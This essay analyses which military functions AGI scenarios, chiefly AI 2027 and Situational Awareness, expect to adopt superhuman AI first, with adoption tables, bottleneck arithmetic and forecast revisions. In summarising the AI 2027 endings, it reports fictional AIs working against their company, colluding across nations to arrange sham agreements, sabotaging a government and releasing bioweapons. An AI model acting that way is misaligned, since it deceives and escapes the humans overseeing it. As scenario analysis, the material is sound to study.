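# Which military functions AGI scenarios assume will absorb superhuman AI first

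## What it means for a military function to absorb AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. An AGI scenario is a dated, step-by-step account of how AI might reach and pass human ability and what would follow. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month through 2027 and more loosely into the 2030s. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the earlier essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence will give a decisive economic and military advantage.

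"Superhuman" should refer to a specific task, because AI can beat the best human experts at one kind of work and remain mediocre at another. *AI 2027* dates a superhuman coder, which does the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply, to March 2027, and artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best human at every cognitive task, to December of that year.

Much of the plot in these texts depends on their military claims. In *AI 2027*, the new weapons do not exist yet by August 2027, but American officials already wonder whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in AI might leave an opponent blind and defenceless. The White House has the Pentagon draw up a plan to attack Chinese datacentres, and diplomats consider what an arms-control treaty might look like. In November, China's leader fears that advanced AI would let the United States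 bring down his government, and he offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's executives tell the President that there is no reason to stop while winning, and he agrees.

So the story's leaders race, threaten and bargain over military effects that nobody has yet produced. Their behaviour is believable. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), describes two countries, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The trailing country can attack the leader's AI programme or wait. If the benefits of AI grow gradually, waiting does it no unacceptable harm and attacking is a losing move. If AI can quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or coerce a rival great power with acceptable losses, waiting may be the worse choice. The trailing country has to decide based on whether it expects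 such an advantage, so a mistaken military forecast could start a war as easily as a correct one.

Specialists have not settled which forecast to believe. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) asks whether AGI would alter the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive tools more widely available. In ChinaTalk's *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, the interviewer told Michael Horowitz, a scholar of military technology, that some technology executives describe AGI as a Manhattan Project moment. Horowitz answered that frontier AI's effect on national power was very uncertain.

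### Four parts of a claim

Nobody can check the statement that AI will transform war. A military claim becomes checkable once someone splits it into four parts:

- the function, meaning the kind of work involved, such as cyber operations, intelligence analysis, planning or undersea warfare;
- the date;
- the strategic effect, meaning a change in what a rival state can do or will risk;
- the physical things that the effect requires.

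The weapons that Kokotajlo and colleagues list for 2028 include drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, ready to attack in unison. The function here is undersea warfare, and the effect is that the enemy loses its second-strike force, the nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and strike back. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that perhaps a few thousand drones would be enough. Each drone would also need a sensor good enough to keep track of a quiet submarine, energy for a long patrol, and a way to receive the order to attack, none of which the entry covers.

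The officials' fear of an opponent left blind by cyberattack, by contrast, includes a function and a very large effect but no firm date, because August 2027 is when officials start to worry, not when anyone goes blind. It also includes no physical requirements. There may be none, but equipment does affect the outcome, since a country with buried cables, spare radars and couriers is harder to blind than one without them.

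When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were somewhat later. They thought that progress during that year could plausibly run up to about five times slower or faster than in the story, so a missed month is weak evidence against the forecast. The order in which military functions take up AI is a better test, because slower progress overall would not change it.

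### Access, trial, absorption, effect

A military function has absorbed AI when it does its regular work with AI and would perform clearly worse without it. For example, twelve analysts in a navy office might write a daily report on ship movements at four foreign ports. When all twelve receive accounts on an AI model, they have access to AI, but the report might not change at all. The office runs a trial when one team spends three months letting the model sort satellite pictures while colleagues sort the same pictures by hand and compare the results. If, a year later, the model sorts the pictures every morning and the report covers sixty ports, the office has absorbed AI, because the twelve analysts could not produce that report without the model.

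Absorbing AI does not guarantee a strategic effect. For that, a rival government would have to realise that it could no longer gather an invasion fleet unseen, and call off the invasion. Admirals might learn a great deal from reports on sixty ports without changing the rival's options.

Most announcements about military AI concern access. In December 2025 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched GenAI.mil, a military platform running on Google's Gemini model. McSpadden (2025), a retired Air Force intelligence officer, wrote that month that AI was becoming a source of real military power. That may be true, but launching a tool doesn't determine how people will use it. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 went further and required adoption of the newest models within 30 days of their release. According to a reply in War on the Rocks, competition depends on how broadly a military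 integrates a capability, and without the policy, workforce and infrastructure for this, AI will stay in a few enthusiastic offices. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compares the problem to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. He holds that AI's military impact depends mainly on assimilation.

The distinction also appears in the scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department starts buying much more from OpenBrain in late 2026 for cyber work, data analysis and research, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration. A year later, senior officials, at least, have absorbed AI: they rely so heavily on OpenBrain's latest model that losing it would feel like working without a laptop and without their best friend. In the real world, Pruet and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI's output could not yet change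 the foundations of a nation's power, either because AI was not capable enough or because people had not found the right methods.

A change in official American terminology has since made such announcements harder to interpret. On 29 September 2026 the White House published *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". As Giella reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026), the order defines the new term as what US law already calls artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition includes software that predicts when a truck will need new brakes.

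The Pentagon followed on 13 November by renaming its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. According to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's existing programmes continue without interruption, and its mission is now to enable an "SI-First" military. It also supports the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for command and for combining intelligence. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, notes that the new name marks no new technological milestone, and that researchers and companies typically use "artificial superintelligence" for hypothetical systems beyond human-level general intelligence. Some experts call the official term more aspirational than accurate, Terrill writes in *What AI's rebrand to 'super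 intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026). Agencies also use it inconsistently, and Giella found both terms on the websites of several departments. The phrase "SI-First" therefore expresses an intention to use AI heavily. It is not evidence that the military has AI beyond human ability, or that any part of it has absorbed the AI it has.

### Why software functions should go first

Scenario writers and many analysts expect software-first adoption, in which militaries adopt AI for functions that run on existing computers and data before functions that need new equipment. The Council on Foreign Relations, looking ahead to 2026, expected AI to increasingly drive cyber operations, intelligence analysis, logistics and weapons design if progress continued, but it did not list weapons production.

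The simplest reason is that the data already exists. Kokotajlo and colleagues note that the United States collects vast quantities of data on its enemies, and that nearly a million people work in the intelligence community that processes it. An AI analyst can start working on that data without new satellites.

Models are also easy to copy. A navy that wants a second submarine must buy one, whereas a second copy of a model needs only the computing power to run it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's model is still a little worse than the best human hackers in February 2027, but the Defense Department calls it a critical advantage because thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. By June the company runs 250,000 copies of a better model on 6 per cent of its computing power.

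Feedback also matters. A wave of research culminated in 2016 in AlphaGo, a program with superhuman skill at the board game Go. Pruet and colleagues conclude from this research that deep learning, the method behind modern AI, will solve any challenge for which people can measure success, given enough computing power and data. An attempt to break into a test network succeeds or fails within minutes, and a machine can score it.

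The software functions differ in the feedback they give an AI to learn from. Cyber operations have all three advantages. Intelligence analysis has the data and the copying, but an analyst who judges that a foreign leader is bluffing may wait months to find out, or never find out. Planners get quick scores only from wargames, which follow rules that people wrote. *AI 2027* describes a parallel at OpenBrain, where the AI masters coding well before research taste (a sense of which experiments are worth running), because taste has slower feedback and less data to learn from. By that reasoning, cyber should lead and the subtler parts of intelligence and planning should trail some way behind, even though all of them run on software.

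### What holds the other functions back

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones as a case study of eight bottlenecks to AI adoption. They include technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes and political obstacles, all of which can also slow an office of analysts. Industry, testing and integration constraints matter more for functions that need machines such as drones.

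The delays in those functions have five causes. Someone may first have to build and place sensors, because a model cannot detect a submarine from sounds that no microphone recorded. Factories have to produce the drones or missiles in quantity. Engineers have to test them, often in the weather and seas where they will be used. Crews and their commanders need training before they will trust the equipment or know when not to trust it. Finally, the sensors, weapons and crews have to exchange data over networks that an enemy will try to jam.

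A simple formula shows how much such delays matter:

new time = old time × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work, measured in calendar time, that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share goes. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

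Suppose, using invented numbers, that a weapons programme takes 60 months and AI speeds up 40 per cent of the work (design, software, paperwork) tenfold, so p is 0.4 and s is 10. The untouched work still takes 36 months, the rest shrinks from 24 months to 2.4, and the programme takes 38.4 months. Raising s further, even a thousandfold, would save less than 2.4 more months, because the untouched work would still take 36. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

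| Share of the work AI speeds up (p) | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Lower limit, however fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 38.4 months | 36.2 months | 36 months |
| 0.8 | 16.8 months | 12.5 months | 12 months |
| 0.95 | 8.7 months | 3.6 months | 3 months |

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another and that the list of steps is fixed. If steps overlap, speeding up one that nobody is waiting for saves no time.

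*AI 2027* describes this kind of bottleneck in pure software. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times faster than a person, but its research on algorithms goes only four times faster. In the formula, a thirtyfold speed-up that yields a fourfold gain implies a p of about 0.78. The fit is loose, because *AI 2027* also attributes the limited gain to diminishing returns from adding more coders. If AI doesn't speed up about a fifth of the work at a company that makes only software, that share is presumably larger in a shipyard.

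The same caution applies to a thought experiment in Pruet and colleagues. They suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has gained a century of progress while the US Navy is still working through a planned class of twelve missile submarines. This illustrates well how badly procurement schedules would cope with fast science. But the tenfold figure is a value of s for research, and how soon a navy would deploy the new sensors depends on p.

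A serious reply, found in the scenarios, is that superhuman AI would raise p as well as s by redesigning the product and the factory to leave fewer slow steps. In *AI 2027*, both governments set up special economic zones in 2028 where AI acts as central planner and officials waive the usual rules. OpenBrain's AI directs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, including robots. Early electric factories are a loose precedent. Pruet and colleagues recall that these factories used electricity as a direct substitute for the old central source of mechanical power, and suggest that institutions may be handling AI in a similarly unimaginative way today.

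The reply is arithmetically correct, since raising p from 0.4 to 0.8 in the table saves far more time than any increase in s. But the first redesigned factory has to be built using existing factories, power lines and building crews, so the p for building it will be close to the old one. Waiving the rules is also a political decision, which a government could make without superhuman AI or refuse to make even with it. In the story, the generals set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop only after the AI has convinced them that China is building terrifying weapons of its own.

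## AI 2027: cyber and data analysis first, new weapons from 2028

Most of *AI 2027* is about AI research. Only a handful of its entries concern the armed forces, and together they form a schedule. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of OpenBrain executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, a model that OpenBrain's safety team suspects of working against the company. The last three rows of the table come from the "race" ending, in which the committee votes to keep using it. The right-hand column classifies each entry as access, trial or absorption.

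| Date in the story | What happens | Functions | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | The Defense Department contracts directly with OpenBrain, and integration is slow | Cyber, data analysis, R&D | Access |
| February 2027 | The department calls AI hacking a critical advantage, and the President orders cyberattacks on DeepCent | Cyber | Access, perhaps use |
| August 2027 | Officials ask whether a six-month lead could leave a rival blind, and the President asks whether AI is safe in command networks | Cyber, command, data analysis, surveillance | Trials of older models |
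| December 2027 | Military leaders consult Agent-5 directly | Advice to commanders | Absorption at the top |
| Mid-2028 | The military and its suppliers speed up deployment of Agent-5 | Intelligence, command, espionage, weapons | Absorption |
| 2029 | Both countries hold drone swarms, new intercontinental missiles and new interceptors | Weapons | New weapons in service |

### Contracts, hacking and advice

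The late-2026 entry is a single sentence, but a note in the PDF edition describes the contract. It assumes an "other transaction" agreement, which lets the Defense Department skip most of its usual purchasing rules. It also assumes a DX rating, the department's highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill the order ahead of others. The note disclaims any confidence in these details, which it includes only to be concrete. The choice is still informative, because AI 2027 expects integration to be slow even with about the fastest contract available.

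The strongest model also reaches very few people in the Defense Department. In January 2027, OpenBrain limits knowledge of Agent-2's full capabilities to a group that includes about 200 of its own researchers and 50 government officials, 10 of whom are from the department. Ordinary military analysts presumably use an older model.

In February OpenBrain presents Agent-2 to the government. Officials are most interested in its hacking ability, and the Pentagon decides that month that it has a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. AI moves from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. Later that month China steals the model, and the President retaliates with the scenario's first American cyber operation, a set of attacks meant to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks fail to do serious immediate damage because China has already moved 40 per cent of its AI computing power into a single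 guarded zone and closed the zone's external connections. The scenario does not say whether Agent-2 takes part in the attacks.

By August the worry has spread to command networks. According to a note, nobody has yet connected the latest models to them, although the military has tried older models in data analysis and surveillance and has many plans for more. Data analysis was one of the first functions under contract, but most of a year later the military is still only running trials, and with old models.

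Adoption becomes much faster in December. Agent-5 is expensive and access to it is restricted, but cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can talk to it directly, and separate clusters of copies on secure machines handle classified material. Nearly everyone with access uses it for hours a day. Military leadership is therefore the first part of the military that clearly absorbs AI in this story, ahead of the hackers and analysts. This order makes sense because a general who wants advice needs a screen and a clearance, while an intelligence agency has to reorganize the daily work of thousands of people.

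### Software and hardware together in 2028

In mid-2028, having alarmed American commanders about China's weapons, Agent-5 promises them a set of their own that could resist whatever China produces. A note gives five examples, which the authors describe as a very incomplete list of ideas:

- undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines;
- small attack drones that need no radio signal, which a few spies could smuggle in bulk and launch in swarms at datacentres and bases from a few kilometres away;
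- Agent-5 for military intelligence, giving each piece of data more attention than a human analyst could, and reaching better conclusions far faster and more cheaply;
- Agent-5 for command and control, on the grounds that it is by far the best American strategist in every wargame and simulation;
- Agent-5 for espionage and counter-espionage, which covers hacking, recruiting sources, surveillance and interrogation.

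*AI 2027* puts software before machines in its contracts, but not quite in this list, which gives intelligence and command the same date as two kinds of drone. Hacking also appears again in the list, well over a year after officials called it a critical advantage.

One way to reconcile the two is to separate ordinary AI from superhuman AI. Ordinary AI enters data analysis in late 2026. But Agent-2 is still slightly worse than the best human hackers in February 2027, and the August trials use older models. AI 2027 does not show any military function running on superhuman AI until Agent-5 starts advising commanders in December 2027. Most of the remaining functions get it in 2028, within months of one another. Software starts much earlier than the new weapons but reaches full use only shortly before they enter the arsenal. Data analysis takes about a year and a half from contract to full use,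 while the new weapons take about a year from proposal to arsenal.

Intelligence and command also face different obstacles from new weapons. Slow purchasing and doubts about trusting the AI delay its use there through 2027, and neither has to do with manufacturing. The generals overcome their reluctance to take humans out of the loop for command software and drones at the same time. A military that trusted AI sooner could have adopted it for intelligence a year earlier without any new equipment. It would have neither the AI strategist nor the autonomous drones if it never came to trust AI.

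The exact grouping does not support strong conclusions. The list is a footnote of examples attached to a sales pitch, and AI 2027 may put them all in 2028 simply because Agent-5 becomes available then.

### Why cyber comes early and weapons late

Hacking ability arrives early in AI 2027 partly because the training that teaches Agent-1 to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker. The scenario forecasts a score of 85 per cent for early 2026 on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and equates this with a top professional team on tasks that take such a team four hours. An AI company trying to build better AI programmers therefore also produces a hacking capability that the Pentagon can buy, but it would not produce a submarine-hunting drone this way.

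In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025), Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario's text to make it more engaging, expects cyberwarfare to be among the first AI skills that matter to geopolitics. His reasons are that AI is improving especially quickly at coding, that hacking requires no laboratory supplies or bomb-making chemicals, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

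But he is comparing hacking with bioterrorism. His claim that AI will scare people with hacking first doesn't imply that militaries will use AI for hacking before they use it for intelligence analysis. His point about fast progress in coding does apply to militaries, since that progress helps a hacker more than it helps someone trying to read a foreign leader's intentions. The point about supplies distinguishes software work from hardware work, but it gives no reason to rank one software function above another. The number of hackers matters for crime but hardly at all for armies, because they hire the specialists they want.

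Alexander is more persuasive about politics. If AI masters cyberwarfare, he expects intense pressure on governments to step in, and he thinks AI companies will come to be treated like uranium miners, as privately owned but strategically sensitive. In the scenario, this begins when a Chinese cyber operation steals Agent-2 and the White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team. By May, the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the company's models. Cyber could therefore matter first because it draws the state into the AI companies, regardless of its effect on an enemy.

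The late arrival of weapons follows from another assumption, which Alexander calls the software-only singularity. *AI 2027* assumes that AI researchers get enough extra out of existing computers to reach superintelligence in about a year, while the physical economy barely changes. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the result as a datacentre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. Sceptics of rapid change expect AI progress to slow because researchers will run short of computing power for experiments, and they expect factories and regulations to slow AI's use in the economy.

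A schedule built on that assumption will almost automatically put software in 2027 and weapons in 2028. If the sceptics are right about computing power, the gap shrinks, because AI improves more slowly and drone makers have years to build moderately good AI into their products. The order of adoption would then look much less clear-cut. The order therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves, though it remains the better thing to test.

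To explain why new weapons come so soon after superintelligence in *AI 2027*, Alexander draws a parallel with Willow Run, the bomber plant that the American government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. Ford had almost unlimited money, official support, capable managers, and existing factories and workers to draw on. *AI 2027* assumes that superintelligence could do in one year what took wartime officials three, and its 2028 and 2029 weapons dates depend on that assumption. Alexander, one of the paper's five authors, is sceptical of it, though he says his objection rests on vague heuristics and that his co-authors have researched the question carefully.

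AI 2027 describes its forecast through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because it extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. Its guesses become less certain from 2027, when the effects of AI on AI research start to compound. By October 2027, it compares forecasting to predicting the moves of a far stronger chess player. The late-2026 contract is the only military entry in the better-grounded period.

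### The two endings

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds less capable models whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead, then regains it when the government shuts down the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. By February 2028, its new model, Safer-3, outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. When asked for strategies, Safer-3 offers three: hold back, race or make a deal with China. The President chooses to race.

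| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Balance in late 2027 | DeepCent three months behind | Roughly level |
| Cyber operations | Agent-5 could attack China untraceably, but the story shows no attack | Deadlock, then a gradual American advantage |
| New weapons | Promised in mid-2028, in arsenals by 2029 | Drones and missiles in production by May 2028 |
| Agreement | 2029, a sham arranged by the two AIs | July 2028, which the two AIs also arrange |
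| 2030 | The AI kills almost everyone | A bloodless coup ends Communist Party rule in China |

In AI 2027, new weapons appear in 2028 in both endings, although the American AI is deceitful in one and honest in the other. The date evidently does not depend on an AI deceiving military leaders. A frightened rival, superhuman designers and special zones where officials waive the rules are enough, and both endings have all three. In the slowdown ending, most new robots are still going to factories and construction sites in May 2028, although the Pentagon gets first priority. Its robot army is more advanced than human armies but much smaller.

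Neither ending shows the effects that officials feared in August 2027. No cyberattack leaves a country blind and defenceless. Sabotage in the slowdown ending only delays the other side's AI research, and AI 2027 cites an older theoretical paper as predicting that better AI will eventually favour the defender. By then, the most promising ways into China's sealed zone are largely physical: its incoming chips, its few human staff and its power supply. Nobody destroys a second-strike force, and the United States and China never go to war with each other, though both are arming for it.

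AI inside governments decides each ending. In the race ending, the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace that serves neither population, and the joint successor they design later releases biological weapons, which are not on the 2028 list. Drones are used only to hunt down survivors. In the slowdown ending, China's AI secretly makes a deal with the American one. Two years later it sabotages the Communist Party's attempts to suppress protests, and drones assist the coup that follows. Advice to leaders, the first function in the schedule to absorb superhuman AI, matters more than any of the weapons. The new arsenals influence events mainly by frightening people into agreements, so the story never shows whether the undersea drones or the smuggled swarms would have worked.

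### The contracts came early

Only the date in the table's first row has arrived, and the Defense Department acted well before it. In June 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* came out, the department awarded OpenAI an agreement worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. OpenAI's was an other transaction agreement, the type *AI 2027* had guessed. The uses OpenAI described included cyber defence and the analysis of purchasing data, which are close to the scenario's list, and health care for service members, which is not on it.

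The forecast's accuracy depends on the edition. In the PDF of *AI 2027*, the Defense Department "quietly begins contracting" OpenBrain in late 2026, and a later note confirms that the contract starts that year. The real department was about eighteen months ahead of that date. In a later version on the website, the department "quietly but significantly begins scaling up contracting", which is consistent with contracts already existing. The later wording is also harder to prove wrong, because *AI 2027* does not state how large an increase would count as significant.

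In AI 2027, the Pentagon depends on one firm, OpenBrain, which is three to nine months ahead of its competitors, while the real Pentagon signed with four companies. A department with several suppliers can bargain and switch between them, and none of them is in a position to become the government's sole adviser, as OpenBrain does.

Early contracts show that a military has early access to AI, but not that it has absorbed it. Even so, real use came earlier than in AI 2027. American forces used Anthropic's model Claude in the Iran war of 2026, whereas the military in the scenario is still testing older models in August 2027.

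### The authors' own grades and forecasts

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, calculated how fast reality was moving relative to each numerical prediction. Overall, progress on these measures was about 65 per cent as fast as predicted, and most of the predictions without numbers were on pace. Averaging the individual numerical predictions gives 75 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo trust that figure less because nearly half of those predictions concern computing power.

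No military entry received a grade, because the first one falls in late 2026, but two of the remarks bear on the military schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged AI very strong at helping human hackers but could not tell how good it was on its own. That matters because the scenario's cyber advantage comes from thousands of copies working without a human alongside each one. They also found the race closer than they had predicted, with the top American companies zero to two months apart.

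The 65 per cent figure allows a rough re-dating of AI 2027's schedule. The number of months from publication in April 2025 to each event is divided by 0.65. An event set in February 2027, 22 months after publication, would instead arrive after about 34 months, in February 2028.

| Entry | Date in the story | Date at 65 per cent of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking called a critical advantage | February 2027 | February 2028 |
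| Officials fear a rival could be left blind | August 2027 | November 2028 |
| Military leaders consult Agent-5 | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| Deployment across the military | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
| New weapons on both sides | 2029 | 2031 to mid-2032 |

The AI Futures Project applied the same calculation to its central storyline, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence, and moved it from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029. After accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff, it revised the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

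All these dates are stretched versions of the ones in the story. The actual forecasts are medians, dates by which the forecasters think an event is as likely as not to have happened. *AI 2027* puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, but when it came out, Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030.

The medians have since moved in both directions. In July 2025 an update to the forecast pushed the median back by a year and a half. On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was then late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032.

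In April 2026 Kokotajlo reported that his forecast had moved earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's to mid-2030. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete had kept growing fast with new models, and both men now thought it was doubling about every four months, down from five and a half. One of those models, Claude Opus 4.6, had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he now thought an AI able to do year-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability would suffice. He had previously required three-year tasks. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project updated its forecasting model to include company revenue and estimates of how much AI speeds up its users' work.

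On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project published another update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is the runaway improvement that begins when AI does most of the work of improving AI. After a year and a half of revisions, the project's forecast is back to 2027, the year in which the original scenario was set, so the delays in the table above may be too long for the entries that depend only on software.

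These forecasts all give dates for AI progress, but none for military contracts, trials or weapons. The one military entry that can be checked came early, while AI progress was running late. Weapons might run ahead of the AI schedule or behind it. If superintelligence arrives in 2027, drone factories will still need time to build and test what it designs. If it arrives in 2030, the factories will have had three more years of practice building drones that carry ordinary AI, and will be closer to producing the arsenals described in the 2029 entry.

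## Situational Awareness and later scenarios: which functions they put first

*AI 2027* starts its military schedule with a contract for hacking and data analysis and reaches new weapons in 2028. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, instead starts with AI companies automating their own research. Most of the military effects he describes come from the weapons research that follows. He says little about the analysts and staff officers who could use AI on the computers and data they already have.

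### From AI research to new weapons

Aschenbrenner thinks it strikingly plausible that by 2027 a model will be able to do the work of an AI researcher. A company could then run roughly 100 million automated researchers, which he argues would be enough to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. He puts that progress at five orders of magnitude or more, so the same amount of computing would achieve at least 100,000 times as much.

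The resulting superintelligences would move on to other sciences, where he expects a billion of them to do a century's worth of research within years. Physical experiments are the obvious constraint, but he argues that robots could do laboratory work at ten times human speed or more, and that superintelligences would do as much of the work as possible in simulation. He once expected robotics to hold everything back, but now regards it as mainly a software problem that automated researchers could solve. He still allows a few years of delay for solving it, testing robots in the physical world and producing the first ones, before robots can build factories themselves.

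Military research would speed up along with the rest. Aschenbrenner lists three kinds of invention that he thinks could defeat even a nuclear-armed rival:

- sensors, and software to interpret their signals, that locate the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers;
- millions or billions of stealthy drones the size of mice, which slip across the border, find the rival's nuclear forces and sabotage them;
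- missile defences with far better sensors and targeting.

Mass production comes last. Robot factories build more robot factories, and the leading country ends up with millions of interceptors, perhaps thousands for each missile the other side could fire.

In this sequence, research and development is the first military function to use superhuman AI, partly by design. Aschenbrenner would rather not put superintelligence in the field at first. He suggests keeping it in an isolated research environment and deploying only what it invents, such as autonomous weapons with limited abilities, because people could be more confident of controlling those. He doubts this restraint would last long. He also wants the first inventions to be defensive, to protect the United States against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases and drone swarms aimed at its nuclear forces.

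The sequence in *Situational Awareness* has no separate stage for intelligence staff, planners or supply officers. *Situational Awareness* is therefore not evidence that those functions will absorb AI before weapons do, although people often mention it alongside *AI 2027* as if the two agreed.

Aschenbrenner also thinks that if AI improves very quickly, the first superintelligences might be enough for a decisive advantage before anyone has deployed them widely. They could hack a rival's armed forces and shut them down, direct fairly small drone swarms that threaten every opposing leader, or design new biological weapons. Hacking is the only case in his essays where software alone produces the whole strategic effect, because it needs no robots, new sensors or factories. It is also the least developed case. He introduces it with "perhaps" and does not say which systems the AIs would hack or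 how long those systems would stay down.

### The Gulf War comparison

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show how much a technological lead matters in battle. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. As a rule of thumb, an attacker needs three to five times the defender's numbers to dislodge entrenched troops, but the American-led coalition had rough parity at best. It won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He credits a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

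*Situational Awareness* claims that a lead of one, two or three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the technological gap in the 1991 Gulf War. This claim depends on its forecast that a century of military progress will fit into less than a decade. If research runs ten times faster, a three-year lead is worth thirty years of ordinary progress, which matches the 1991 gap. A two-year lead barely matches it, and a one-year lead, worth ten years, falls well short.

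A bigger problem with the comparison is that the coalition's lead was in weapons it had already fielded. The F-117 stealth aircraft had been in service since 1983 and had flown in combat over Panama in 1989. American pilots had dropped laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. Tank crews had used thermal sights for years, and the US Army had been staging large mock battles in the Mojave Desert since the early 1980s. The comparison also leaves out the more than five months that commanders had to ship their forces to the region after Iraq invaded Kuwait, and the more than five weeks their aircraft spent bombing the Iraqi army before the 100 hours began.

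Some of the equipment was new. The US Air Force sent two test aircraft carrying an unfinished ground-surveillance radar, and engineers built a bunker-busting bomb within weeks, using old gun barrels for the casing. Laboratories can therefore help during a war, but the radar and the bomb joined a force that already had trained aircrew, air bases, tankers and control of the sky. A country that led only in the laboratory would have designs and perhaps prototypes, but no stocks of the new weapons, crews who had practised with them, mechanics who could repair them or commanders who had learned their weaknesses from exercises.

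How much this matters depends on how long each side takes to get a design into service. To use hypothetical dates, the leading country might have superhuman designs in 2030 and its rival might have equally good ones in 2032.

| Time from design to service | Leader's weapons arrive | Rival's weapons arrive | Lead in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years for both | 2035 | 2037 | Two years |
| Five years for the leader, three for the rival | 2035 | 2035 | None |
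| Two years for the leader, five for the rival | 2032 | 2037 | Five years |

If both sides take five years, the two-year lead survives but gives no advantage until 2035. If the rival builds faster, the lead disappears. Aschenbrenner gives reason to worry about that case when he argues that China is better than the United States at building things, and notes that in a decade it added roughly as much electricity capacity as America has in total. The last row, where robot factories shorten the leader's wait, is closer to what he has in mind, but those factories come last in his sequence.

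Better plans for existing forces might avoid the wait, since a superhuman strategist could use tanks and aircraft already in service. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that better planning would gain less than people expect. An AGI that could simulate a battle accurately might find the way through a prepared defence with the fewest losses, but those losses would still be heavy. That seems right for an attack on a dug-in army, but less obviously so for deciding where to hide one's own forces or which convoy to send first, where a better plan may involve no extra losses.

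The Gulf War is also no evidence about nuclear deterrence, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner's example of missile defence is Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, in which Israel and its partners intercepted a reported 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but if all 300 were nuclear, three would get through, enough to destroy three cities, and few governments would start a war at that risk. Thousands of interceptors per missile would improve the odds, but building them would again require the robot factories. Finding the submarines first is a separate problem that depends on sensors.

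In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article from Marine Corps University, Zweibelson goes further, imagining American AGI research in 2030 producing defences that make incoming weapons inert. Aschenbrenner likewise suggests that some new paradigm might deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance. Nobody can check either possibility until someone describes a device that would do it.

### A timetable with one military date

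The dates in *Situational Awareness* are mostly about AI and politics:

| Date | What Aschenbrenner expects |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AGI is strikingly plausible |
| 2027 or 2028 | The US government takes charge of some form of AGI project |
| 2028 or 2029 | AI research is automated and accelerating |
| By 2030 | Superintelligence exists |
| Early 2030s | The whole American arsenal is probably obsolete |

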